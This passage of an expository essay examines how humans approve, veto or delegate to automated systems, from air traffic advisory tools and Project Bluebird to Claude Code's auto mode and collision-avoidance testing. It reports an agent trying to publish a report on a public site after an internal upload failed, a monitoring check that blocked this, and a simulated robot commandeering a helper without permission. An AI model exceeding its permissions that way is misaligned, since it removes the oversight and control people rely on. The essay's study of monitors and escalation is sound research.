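Experienced controllers can evidently solve a conflict they did not find themselves if something shows it to them. The experiment timed their responses to conflicts the software had detected, so it can't show how they would cope with one the software missed.

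In the four-minute example, suppose software normally resolves conflicts by itself but this time does nothing. A controller with working highlights notices after two minutes, just in time to order a turn of less than 60 degrees. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, people without highlights noticed the failure 23.6 seconds later. That delay would take this controller past the limit of 2 minutes 15 seconds. A controller who notices after three minutes has 60 seconds for a job that takes 75, too little to keep the aircraft 5 miles apart. The crews may then have to rely on their resolution advisories.

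### Would controllers accept their own advice?

Controllers have rejected several advanced advisory tools. One suspected reason is that the software solves problems differently from them. For example, it may look for the shortest route when a controller wants a simple solution that is easy to monitor. Westin (2017), working with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, tested this explanation in *Strategic Conformance*. The title refers to how closely software's way of solving a problem matches the user's.

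The researchers used replayed human solutions as the computer's advice, because software that thinks like a particular controller is difficult to build. Sixteen controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, first resolved a series of simulated conflicts by hand. Two weeks later they faced the same conflicts, with the map rotated and the place names changed, and received advice that they believed came from a computer. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

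| Condition | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers clearly accepted familiar advice more often. Heavy traffic raised acceptance by about as much, although it didn't improve the advice. Westin suggests that busy controllers may not have evaluated the advice fully. Accepting it may also have been a sensible trade-off, since the researchers had told them that it would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Because of that assurance, the experiment can't show whether they would have caught dangerous advice.

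Some of the advice came in approval mode and some in veto mode, and the researchers found no difference between the two. The controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out, so the mode rarely affected what happened.

Most surprisingly, controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions when these were replayed to them. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers each solve the same conflict four times in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Seven always turned one aircraft behind the other, four always turned one in front, and three did each twice. The controllers were much less consistent about details such as whether to turn left or right. A replay could therefore match a controller's general approach and still differ from what that controller would have done that day.

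In the next stage, five of these controllers, all experienced, accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one said there was no reason to distrust it. Nine trainees were more selective, accepting 78 per cent of the advice that matched their own style and 67 per cent of the rest. With so few trainees, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

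Controllers can reasonably accept safe advice that they mildly dislike, and doing so saves time. But their approval is a formality if they would accept unsafe advice just as readily, and a 95 per cent approval rate could occur in either case. Matching the advice to a controller's style could make this worse. Westin warns that such a match can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs. A tool that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, which that controller is least likely to question.

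### Project Bluebird

The most thoroughly documented attempt to build an AI controller is Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers tested two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, on a version of the practical exams that NATS sets for trainee controllers in the first months of training. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews, while Falcon searches mathematically for efficient routes that meet the safety requirements.

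Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a separate assessor gave the final grades. To check that the grading was consistent, the researchers had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors' rankings agreed moderately well (an average correlation of 0.59), and they agreed at least as well on the agents as on the trainees.

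| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in everything to pass, so both agents failed. Yet according to the assessors' comments on safety, neither agent let aircraft get too close. They faulted Hawk for one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, an aircraft that has to climb through another's altitude should first be cleared only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. A controller who clears it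 all the way up, intending to stop it later, is relying on being free to speak at the right moment.

This rule is important for approval mode because if every instruction already in force is safe by itself, a proposal can wait for the controller's answer, and a missed answer wastes some fuel or causes some delay. But if the agent's plan depends on a correction two minutes from now, someone has to approve that correction in time. The lead of a group of drones could likewise give only orders that stay safe if no further order follows.

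The exams don't show how well an agent and a controller would work together. Hawk and Falcon sent their instructions straight to the simulated aircraft, and the instructors observed and graded but had no role in approving or stopping instructions. The researchers also left out radio conversation and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

The next step is testing with live traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) lists the first live "shadow" trial of a sector of airspace among the project's aims, and Aerospace America describes an experiment planned for 2026 in which an agent would receive real-time aircraft data. In a shadow trial, the software works alongside the controllers but its instructions don't reach pilots, so the controllers keep all their authority. No results appear to be public yet.

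AI is due to influence less urgent decisions about real flights. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* describes trials over the Atlantic in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. AI models identify where small changes of altitude would prevent contrails that warm the climate, and the changes go through the usual air traffic control channels. Approval should put little burden on controllers, because one who is too busy to agree can leave the aircraft where it is.

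The United States is spending more, but it is less clear whether the spending affects controllers' authority. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports an $875 million effort by the Federal Aviation Administration to make the airspace more efficient. That aim doesn't necessarily require software to propose instructions for keeping individual aircraft apart.

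### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. The second issue of its concept paper on AI (2024) sets out three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that teams up with one, and AI that largely replaces one.

| Level | What the AI does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full |
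| 1B | Supports the human's decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the human's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the human if needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A tool that highlights conflicts fits EASA's level 1A, and one that suggests a turn for the controller to read out fits 1B. If the controller presses "accept" and the software sends the instruction, the tool is closer to 2A. Veto mode seems to belong at 2B, because the software can act without the controller's agreement. At that level, EASA expects the human and the AI to share an understanding of the situation and be able to redistribute tasks as it changes.

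The 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. An agent that handled live traffic the way Hawk handled its exams, with nobody approving or supervising its instructions, would be at level 3. Bluebird falls under the British regulator, which is separate from EASA.

Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the levels don't specify how long the human has to object. In the NASA simulation, about half of the instructions came more than 30 seconds after the conflict was detected. A controller with 15 seconds to veto the software's solution could therefore often reject it but would not yet have a better one.

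## Software agents that ask a human to decide

Software agents are programs built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, that write code, send email and change files on people's behalf. An agent's human lead may be asleep when a proposal arrives, unlike an air traffic controller, who is at least at the console. *Running auto mode in production*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, quotes a customer who started a programming agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m.

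An absent lead is less dangerous with software agents than with drones, because a program can usually stop and wait, while a waiting drone keeps flying towards the hazard. Many of a program's steps can also be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. By early January 2026, though, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

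When actions are this quick, requests can pile up. If five agents each ask a question every ten minutes, the lead gets 30 questions an hour. At two minutes each, answering them takes the full hour.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's customer database overnight and is about to delete 2,000 records that look like duplicates.

Either the agent or a separate check can trigger a question. The agent may notice a reason for doubt, such as two "duplicates" with different dates of birth. A separate check may flag the step because mass deletion is risky however confident the agent is. Claude Code's "auto mode" has such a check, a second program that reviews each action and blocks the dangerous ones. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check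 blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

The agent then postpones the deletion and continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can correct postcodes, but it shouldn't merge the accounts that the doubtful records belong to.

The agent's request should let the lead decide without redoing the work. The agent should show a few of the doubtful pairs, give the number of records affected, and say what it will do if the lead doesn't reply by a stated time.

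If the lead is asleep, the time allowed for a reply will pass. The safe default for a deletion is to leave the records alone and list the question for the morning, but if a step is easy to undo, the default can be to go ahead. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This limit is sensible while somebody is at the keyboard, but overnight it probably stops the work until morning.

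Finally, the agent records what it asked, who answered, and what it did. If a "yes" arrives at 7 a.m., the agent can use the record to check whether the database has changed since it asked. A drone pilot's approval needs an expiry time for the same reason. The record also saves the lead from answering the same question twice.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that uses learned deferral, and so judges from experience whose decision to trust, should ask the lead if

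expected loss from acting > expected loss from the human's decision + cost of delay + cost of interruption

Transfer-of-control strategies weigh much the same things, but the Electric Elves researchers set many of the numbers by hand. A language-model agent often has to estimate for itself the chance that it is wrong, which is the most important of these numbers.

In an invented example, a wrong deletion takes 600 minutes of staff time to repair, and 10 per cent of the agent's deletions are wrong. The lead catches eight in ten of the wrong deletions and never blocks a correct one. Asking the lead adds 5 minutes of delay and 10 minutes of interruption. The table compares an agent that estimates its error rate correctly with one that estimates it at 2 per cent.

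| | Accurate agent (10%) | Overconfident agent (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from acting | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Expected loss after the lead's decision | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Delay and interruption | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total loss from asking | 27 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Choice | Ask | Act |

The overconfident agent applies the rule correctly but gets the wrong answer. Its deletions lose 60 minutes on average, so each decision not to ask wastes an average of 33 minutes. The lead has no chance to notice the error because the agent never sends a request. An underconfident agent asks too often. If its deletions were wrong only 1 per cent of the time but it estimated 10 per cent, it would ask every time and lose about 16 minutes where acting would have lost 6.

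An agent may not need to ask if it can make the step easier to undo. If it copies the records first, so that a mistake takes 30 minutes to repair, and the chance of a mistake is 10%, acting without asking loses an average of 3 minutes. Interrupting the lead would take 15 minutes, so asking wouldn't be worthwhile even if the lead always answered correctly.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out a rule for when to ask, for an agent that keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed. The paper proves a link between the rule's performance and how well that estimate matches reality, and in its simulations the rule fails when the match is poor. The helper is a stronger AI model, which is easier to reach at night than a person.

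Language models often misjudge their own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested them on yes-or-no predictions, with a fixed penalty for each error and each human review. The models differed widely in how readily they escalated, and neither their size nor their design predicted it. Some were overconfident and others underconfident, and a smaller and a larger model of the same family could err in opposite directions. Upgrading an agent that asks for review too often could therefore produce one that asks too rarely. Telling the models the penalties and letting them reason at length brought their choices close to the best possible, but few real decisions come with the penalties already worked out.

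Another approach, which doesn't rely on the agent's confidence, is to have a separate program choose who acts. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained a manager program to choose whether a human or an AI should drive a car. The manager steps in only when the car breaks a limit, such as the distance to another vehicle, and learns by trial and error to choose drivers who won't make it step in again. In some cases the team reached about 187 per cent of the best single driver's performance. The human drivers were simulated, so the study did not test whether an inattentive person could take the wheel.

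An agent also has to ask the right question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, gives agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that comes to light only as the work proceeds. It scores their questions by combining precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

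Asking the lead too many questions lowers an agent's score. Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks ten questions and covers three of the gaps scores 0.43, while one that asks only two questions, each covering a different gap, scores 0.67 even though it misses the other two.

Leading programming agents did well on the tasks when they had all the information but badly when some was missing. Some were confident in wrong beliefs and didn't notice that information was missing, some recognised their uncertainty but made the error anyway, and some asked vague questions. Training a mid-sized model on a version of the score improved its questions and results, including on kinds of task it hadn't trained on.

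*CONTRA* (2026) looks for choices the user has left open and asks only about those that would change what the program does, which it checks partly by running code. It also drops questions that earlier answers have settled. Filtering questions by their consequences follows from the deferral rule, because if both answers lead to the same program, the lead's decision can't prevent any loss and asking only interrupts the lead.

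### How often agents ask and people approve

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Requests for approval made up 11 per cent. Claude itself assigned these categories by reading the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A good escalation rule would lead to more questions on complex tasks, but so would asking at random and more often on long tasks.

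By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Many users stopped approving individual steps as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. They had moved from approving each step to overriding the agent when something looked wrong, which works as long as they are watching and the step can be undone.

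According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users who stayed in approval mode accept 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, so they are willing to say no when they have a view on the question.

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past auto mode's check. Its published totals give the following breakdown:

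| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 per cent. Requiring both approvals would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added six catches in more than a thousand. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Nobody was hurrying them, so a lead can lose the ability to use a veto because there are too many requests, even with enough time for each one.

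In the database example, asking is worthwhile only if the lead catches more than a quarter of the wrong deletions. If the lead catches 13.6 per cent, asking loses about 67 minutes on average, compared with 60 for acting without asking.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and a tester working on somebody else's code has less to lose than a developer whose own customers are in the database. A lead would also need to know how many harmless commands the check stopped, which Anthropic doesn't report, because a check that blocked every command would catch every harmful one. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, but it is not known how many of those blocks were justified.

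Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Leads can now follow that advice more easily, because someone who sees three requests a day can read them.

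### Experiments on handing over control

In four recent experiments, people shared control with software agents. None of the experiments varied how long people had to decide, so they provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure, although time mattered in some of them.

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had 50 people play an office game with a simulated robot, sorting books and filing documents. Ten people worked with each of five versions of the robot, for three rounds of eight minutes. The fifth version switched automatically between the behaviours of the other four. For example, it answered the doorbell without asking, but asked when it wasn't sure which label the person needed.

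| Robot's behaviour | Average score | Messages per round | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for commands | 206 | 0 | – |
| Asks what to do | 197 | 73 | 27% answered |
| Suggests a step and waits for a yes | 203 | 38 | 66% accepted |
| Acts, then informs the person | 211 | 5 | 16% answered |
| Switches between these | 220 | 21 | 42% accepted |

The paper concludes that teams did best with the switching robot, but the differences in score weren't statistically significant. The evidence from the doorbell is firmer. The doorbell announced a delivery, which the team lost if nobody answered in time. The two versions of the robot that could answer without permission took in significantly more deliveries than the other three. When a decision had a short deadline, it was better for the robot to act without asking, at least when a mistake did little harm.

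The robot that asked what to do had the lowest average, below even the one that never spoke. It sent a question roughly every seven seconds, and people busy with their own documents missed many of them. To reply, they also had to move a hand from the keyboard to the mouse. People responded far more often when the robot proposed a step and they only had to approve it.

In hand-and-brain chess, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), eight club players chose their role each turn, and a chess program took the other. The players switched roles in 133 of 381 choices. Moves after a switch lost an average of 0.43 pawns, compared with 0.33 when the player kept the same role.

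Nargund and colleagues suggest that deciding who decides takes extra mental effort. That is plausible, but players also tended to switch in more critical positions, where errors are more likely anyway, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. If the extra effort is real, a lead with six seconds would have to spend part of that time on it.

The researchers also trained a program to predict switches from the players' gaze, facial expressions and positions on the board. It was right about 65 per cent of the time. Players kept their role in 65 per cent of turns, so always predicting "no switch" would have done about as well, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the program made a prediction every second rather than once a turn. An agent can't yet be relied on to judge from a lead's face when to offer control.

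*Delegating without seeing the answer.* In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament of 24 matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part, an AI teammate could interrupt a question and answer on its own. A wrong answer lost points and shut the whole team out of that question. Between questions, teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game.

The researchers estimate that muting raised the average score of eight of the nine teams. In hindsight, only 9 per cent of mutes came at the best moment, while 73 per cent came too late, usually after the AI had lost points, and 18 per cent came too early, by nearly ten questions on average. The researchers also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which can't be right, because the early mutes would shift the average by less than two questions. Teams had no countdown when they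 muted, so their lateness shows how long people take to learn that an agent is unreliable. A mute also lasts for the rest of the game, which makes an early mistake more harmful.

In the other part, teams gave their own answer, saw the suggestions of two AIs, and then decided. Their first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent. Choosing the better of the two AIs for each question in hindsight would have been right 78 per cent of the time. This is one of the cases in which people and AI together did better than either alone, partly because the questions were written to exploit the weaknesses of each.

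The AIs' stated confidence gave teams almost no help in choosing an answer. When teams relied on it, they were right 52 per cent of the time. An AI's agreement could also mislead them. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative in 61 per cent of cases, according to the published version by Gor and colleagues. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so newer agents may do better in both respects.

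In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) put 30 people in charge of two robots in a simulated rescue. One robot explored by itself and the other helped whoever the human chose. After about four minutes, the exploring robot, without asking the human, ordered the helper to assist it. The exploring robot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also began leaving more decisions to them and gave them a button to stop it from using the helper.

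Average trust fell from 66 to 60 and then 59 in the group that got only the promise, and from 64 to 62 and then 55 in the group that also got more control. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and six of the 15 people who had the button never pressed it. Trust fell significantly over time, but every participant saw the robot overstep, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall the overstepping caused. The simulation also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second.

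The thesis covers unanswered requests in more detail. The robots had to wait for the human's decision on many obstacles and victims, with no timeout. Some participants missed a prompt in the chat or pressed the wrong button, which left a robot idle. One participant felt that control could slip away "because the robot could stop asking questions", but the robot may well have already asked and been waiting for the reply.

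*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, states in general terms that escalation fails if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide, and that repeated requests for approval are themselves a burden. The office game and the testers' declining attention support both points. The survey recommends bringing back transfer-of-control methods and extending them to account for whether a step can be undone, what the agent has permission to do, and whether the human is available. It also recommends that agents keep a list of outstanding commitments, so that after a failure they coordinate with someone instead of just trying again.

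The survey doesn't test these proposals. Availability looks easiest to add, because an agent's record shows how quickly its lead has been answering. If three questions since midnight have gone unanswered, the agent can save the fourth for the morning and continue with the postcodes. Expertise is harder to add, because a quick "yes" looks the same in the record whether or not the lead understood the question.

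## Testing an escalation rule before and after it is put into use

Testers can use a log of questions and answers to count how often a wingman consulted its lead. To find out whether it consulted the lead about the right decisions, they also need a set of decisions for which someone has judged whether the lead's answer would have improved the result. They can then count three kinds of failure. In a missed escalation, the wingman acts alone on a decision that the lead would have made better. In a needless escalation, it asks the lead, but the answer doesn't improve the result. In a late escalation, it asks about the right decision, but the answer arrives too late to help.

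A hypothetical test covers 1,000 decisions, and the wingman would get 100 of them wrong if it acted alone. Each wrong action does 100 points of harm, and each request to the lead adds 2 points of harm through interruption and delay. The lead always answers correctly, but if the answer is late, the wingman has already acted.

| | Never ask | Use the rule | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0 | 150 | 1,000 |
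| Missed escalations | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Late escalations | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Needless escalations | 0 | 70 | 900 |
| Harm from wrong actions | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Cost of requests | 0 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Total loss | 10,000 | 4,300 | 6,500 |

Always asking the lead misses nothing but does worse than the rule, because 1,000 requests keep the lead so busy that 45 of the important answers come too late. Testers have to measure this delay under the full load. A quarter of the important answers were late under the rule, and if testers assumed the same share for 1,000 requests, always asking would appear to lose only 4,500 points and look almost as good as the rule.

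### Simulating encounters

Collision avoidance researchers have a well-tried way of making such comparisons. They build a statistical model of how aircraft come close to each other, simulate a large number of encounters with and without the safety system, and vary how the pilots respond. This gives a risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

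A near-collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 0.2 means the system removes 80 per cent of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk.

The ratio depends heavily on how pilots respond. In a hypothetical example, the risk falls to a tenth if the pilot follows an advisory correctly, stays the same if the pilot does nothing, and rises by half if the pilot goes the opposite way.

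| Correct | No response | Opposite | Calculation | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.225 | 0.535 |

The same software removes 80 per cent of the risk with the more compliant pilots and less than half of it with the others.

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, based their model of pilots on 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By this lenient test, pilots followed 56 per cent of instructions to climb or descend, but only 29 per cent of instructions to reverse direction.

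They then simulated 3,976,080 dangerous encounters under four assumptions about how pilots respond to TCAS:

- they always respond;
- they respond 86 per cent of the time;
- they respond to 66 per cent of instructions to climb or descend and to all other advisories;
- their chance of responding to an instruction to climb or descend depends on the details of the encounter.

The estimated risk rose with each step down this list. The averages had understated the risk because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters that were most dangerous without TCAS.

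In a simple example, half of all encounters are mild and half are severe, and the severe ones account for 80 per cent of the risk. Pilots respond correctly to 90 per cent of advisories in mild encounters and 50 per cent in severe ones, and otherwise do nothing. Applying the average response rate of 70 per cent to every encounter gives a risk ratio of 0.37, while using the separate rates gives 0.48.

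A drone pilot's average response time could be misleading in the same way. A pilot who answers requests in four seconds on average may take much longer when several things are going wrong at once, which is when the most important requests are likely to come. A simulation therefore needs separate response times for each kind of situation.

Test results also depend on which encounters are simulated. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results that compare a version of ACAS X with TCAS. Near-collisions were 17 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS in a set of 75 million simulated encounters, and 54 per cent less likely in a set of 100,000. Neither percentage means much without a description of the encounters used.

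A risk ratio also adds together failures that most people would judge differently. LeClair and colleagues separate collisions that a system fails to prevent from collisions that it causes on an otherwise safe flight. Of 100 aircraft that would crash without any system, one design might fail to save ten, while another might fail to save four and cause six new crashes. Both designs have a risk ratio of 0.1, but LeClair and colleagues argue for a stricter limit on the crashes a system causes.

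One proposed set of limits for automatic ground collision avoidance is adapted from the rules for TCAS. The system may fail to clear terrain at most once in 1,000 flight hours. It may create a collision risk at most once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 in cruise. An escalation rule can also create a risk, for instance by making a drone hold its course and wait for an answer when it would otherwise have turned away safely on its own.

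### What the proofs about ACAS X cover

Unlike a simulation, which samples encounters, a mathematical proof covers every encounter that fits its assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) works out which arrangements of two aircraft make the advice from ACAS X safe.

Checking the ACAS X collision avoidance software directly was impractical. Its main table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, which would give at least half a trillion cases to check, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). Researchers instead wrote formulas for "safe regions". If an aircraft is in the safe region for a climb advisory and its pilot follows the advisory in any permitted way, no near-collision can result.

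*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates one of the theorems compactly. The theorem assumes that the aircraft start in a safe situation. The system may then issue a new advisory, but only one that passes the safety test, and the aircraft fly on. The theorem states that the aircraft never collide, however often this cycle repeats.

This doesn't guarantee that every advisory in the real table passes the test. When researchers compared the table with the safe regions, they proved parts of it safe but found counterexamples elsewhere.

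The early proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line at a constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues dropped this assumption and treated the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may make the worst possible move. They proved that a pilot who starts in a safe region always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The proof requires a limit on how hard the other aircraft can climb or descend, and it doesn't show that the pilot will choose a safe manoeuvre. At Überlingen, for example, the Tupolev's crew had a safe manoeuvre available but flew a different one.

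Engineers could try to prove similar properties of a drone wingman, such as that it never acts on an expired approval, or never treats silence as consent when its radio link is down. Such a proof wouldn't show that the expiry time was sensible.

Software that learns its behaviour is harder to check. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describes an attempt to check a tiny neural network with two inner layers of 16 units each. The researchers divided the possible situations into 23.2 million blocks, of which about 185,000 were critical enough to need a proof. The method proved 21,400 of these safe, or 12 per cent.

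### Searching for failures

Modern collision avoidance fails so rarely that random simulations can run for a very long time without producing a near-collision. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures by having a learning algorithm control the random events in a simulation, such as when a pilot turns or climbs. The algorithm gains points for causing a near-collision and loses points for using unlikely events and for how far apart the aircraft stayed. Over many attempts, it learns to find the most likely ways for a near-collision to happen. It doesn't need any information about how the safety system works internally.

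Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X in this way while the FAA was developing it. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. They chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision and then steered the simulation towards one, so 18 in 100 isn't a failure rate.

In one of the 18, a pilot received an advisory to climb. During the five seconds the simulation allowed for the pilot to react, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed the advisory, but the pilot again took time to react, and the aircraft came too close.

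The simulated pilots always complied and the sensors made no errors, so the search couldn't find failures that begin with a disobedient pilot or a bad measurement. It also couldn't show that the other 82 encounters were safe, because the algorithm may have missed a way to make them fail.

To test an escalation rule, the algorithm could control when a hazard appears, when another wingman sends a request, when the radio fails and how long the lead takes to answer. It would probably find failures like the late climb, in which the lead answers correctly but the situation changes before the drone acts.

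### Ground collision avoidance for light aircraft

The FAA has sponsored tests of a NASA system that adapts the F-16's ground collision avoidance to small aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 60,000 simulated situations for a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, under varying conditions such as speed, wind, bank angle and errors in the terrain map. The system protected the aircraft in 98.45 per cent of them. Many of the failures happened near the aircraft's minimum flying speed in very mountainous terrain.

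The researchers then ran the software on more than 3,000 hours of recordings from over 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in California, to see whether it would have stepped in. In 34.05 per cent of the flights, the system would have activated at least once when it wasn't needed. Most of these activations were near airports, where pilots fly low on purpose. Some happened while pilots were practising emergency landings, or landing and taking off again without stopping.

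In the simulations, too, most activations left the aircraft well above the ground. The F-16's designers had set their limit on nuisance activations to prevent such early interventions. If a third of flights included an unnecessary activation, many pilots would probably switch the system off.

LeClair and colleagues got better results with a different version of the software in a real aircraft. In 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, they reported few nuisance activations, even near airports. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the software and equipment differed. But a test crew flies planned manoeuvres, so it may miss situations that come up in 8,000 ordinary flights and that a planner might not think of.

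The recordings have weaknesses too. They gave only the aircraft's position, altitude and ground speed, so Hook and colleagues had to estimate other details, such as bank angle. The researchers traced at least one false activation to the recorded elevation. A recording also cannot show how a pilot would have reacted if the software had taken the controls.

### Trials with people

Simulated people do what their programmers expect. The simulated human in the Flip-Team tests followed a formula and couldn't become bored or confused. Trials with real people can show how long they take to answer, which mistakes they make, and whether they notice that the wingman needs them. Engineers can then put these measurements into a simulation and run it many more times than they could repeat the trials with volunteers.

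Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, describe STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying how pilots share control with AI. A participant flies a fighter on a mission that includes radio calls, refuelling, simulated strikes and areas to avoid. The preliminary study compared flying with no help, with an autopilot the participant could switch on, and with an AI that recommended when it should take over altitude and heading. The participant could accept or reject the AI's recommendations.

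| Average result | No help | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced mental load. The results support this only weakly, because the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any test of statistical significance. Practice may also explain part of the improvement. The paper lists the sessions in the order no help, autopilot, AI, repeated once, with nearly the same mission each time. If everyone flew them in that order, participants always had more practice when they flew with the AI than in the two sessions before it.

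Researchers could learn more about escalation from the testbed if they deliberately made some of the AI's recommendations wrong. They could then measure how often participants accepted those recommendations and how long they took to decide. STAR-SKY also has an automatic mode, in which the AI takes control by itself under preset conditions, but the pilot study didn't include it.

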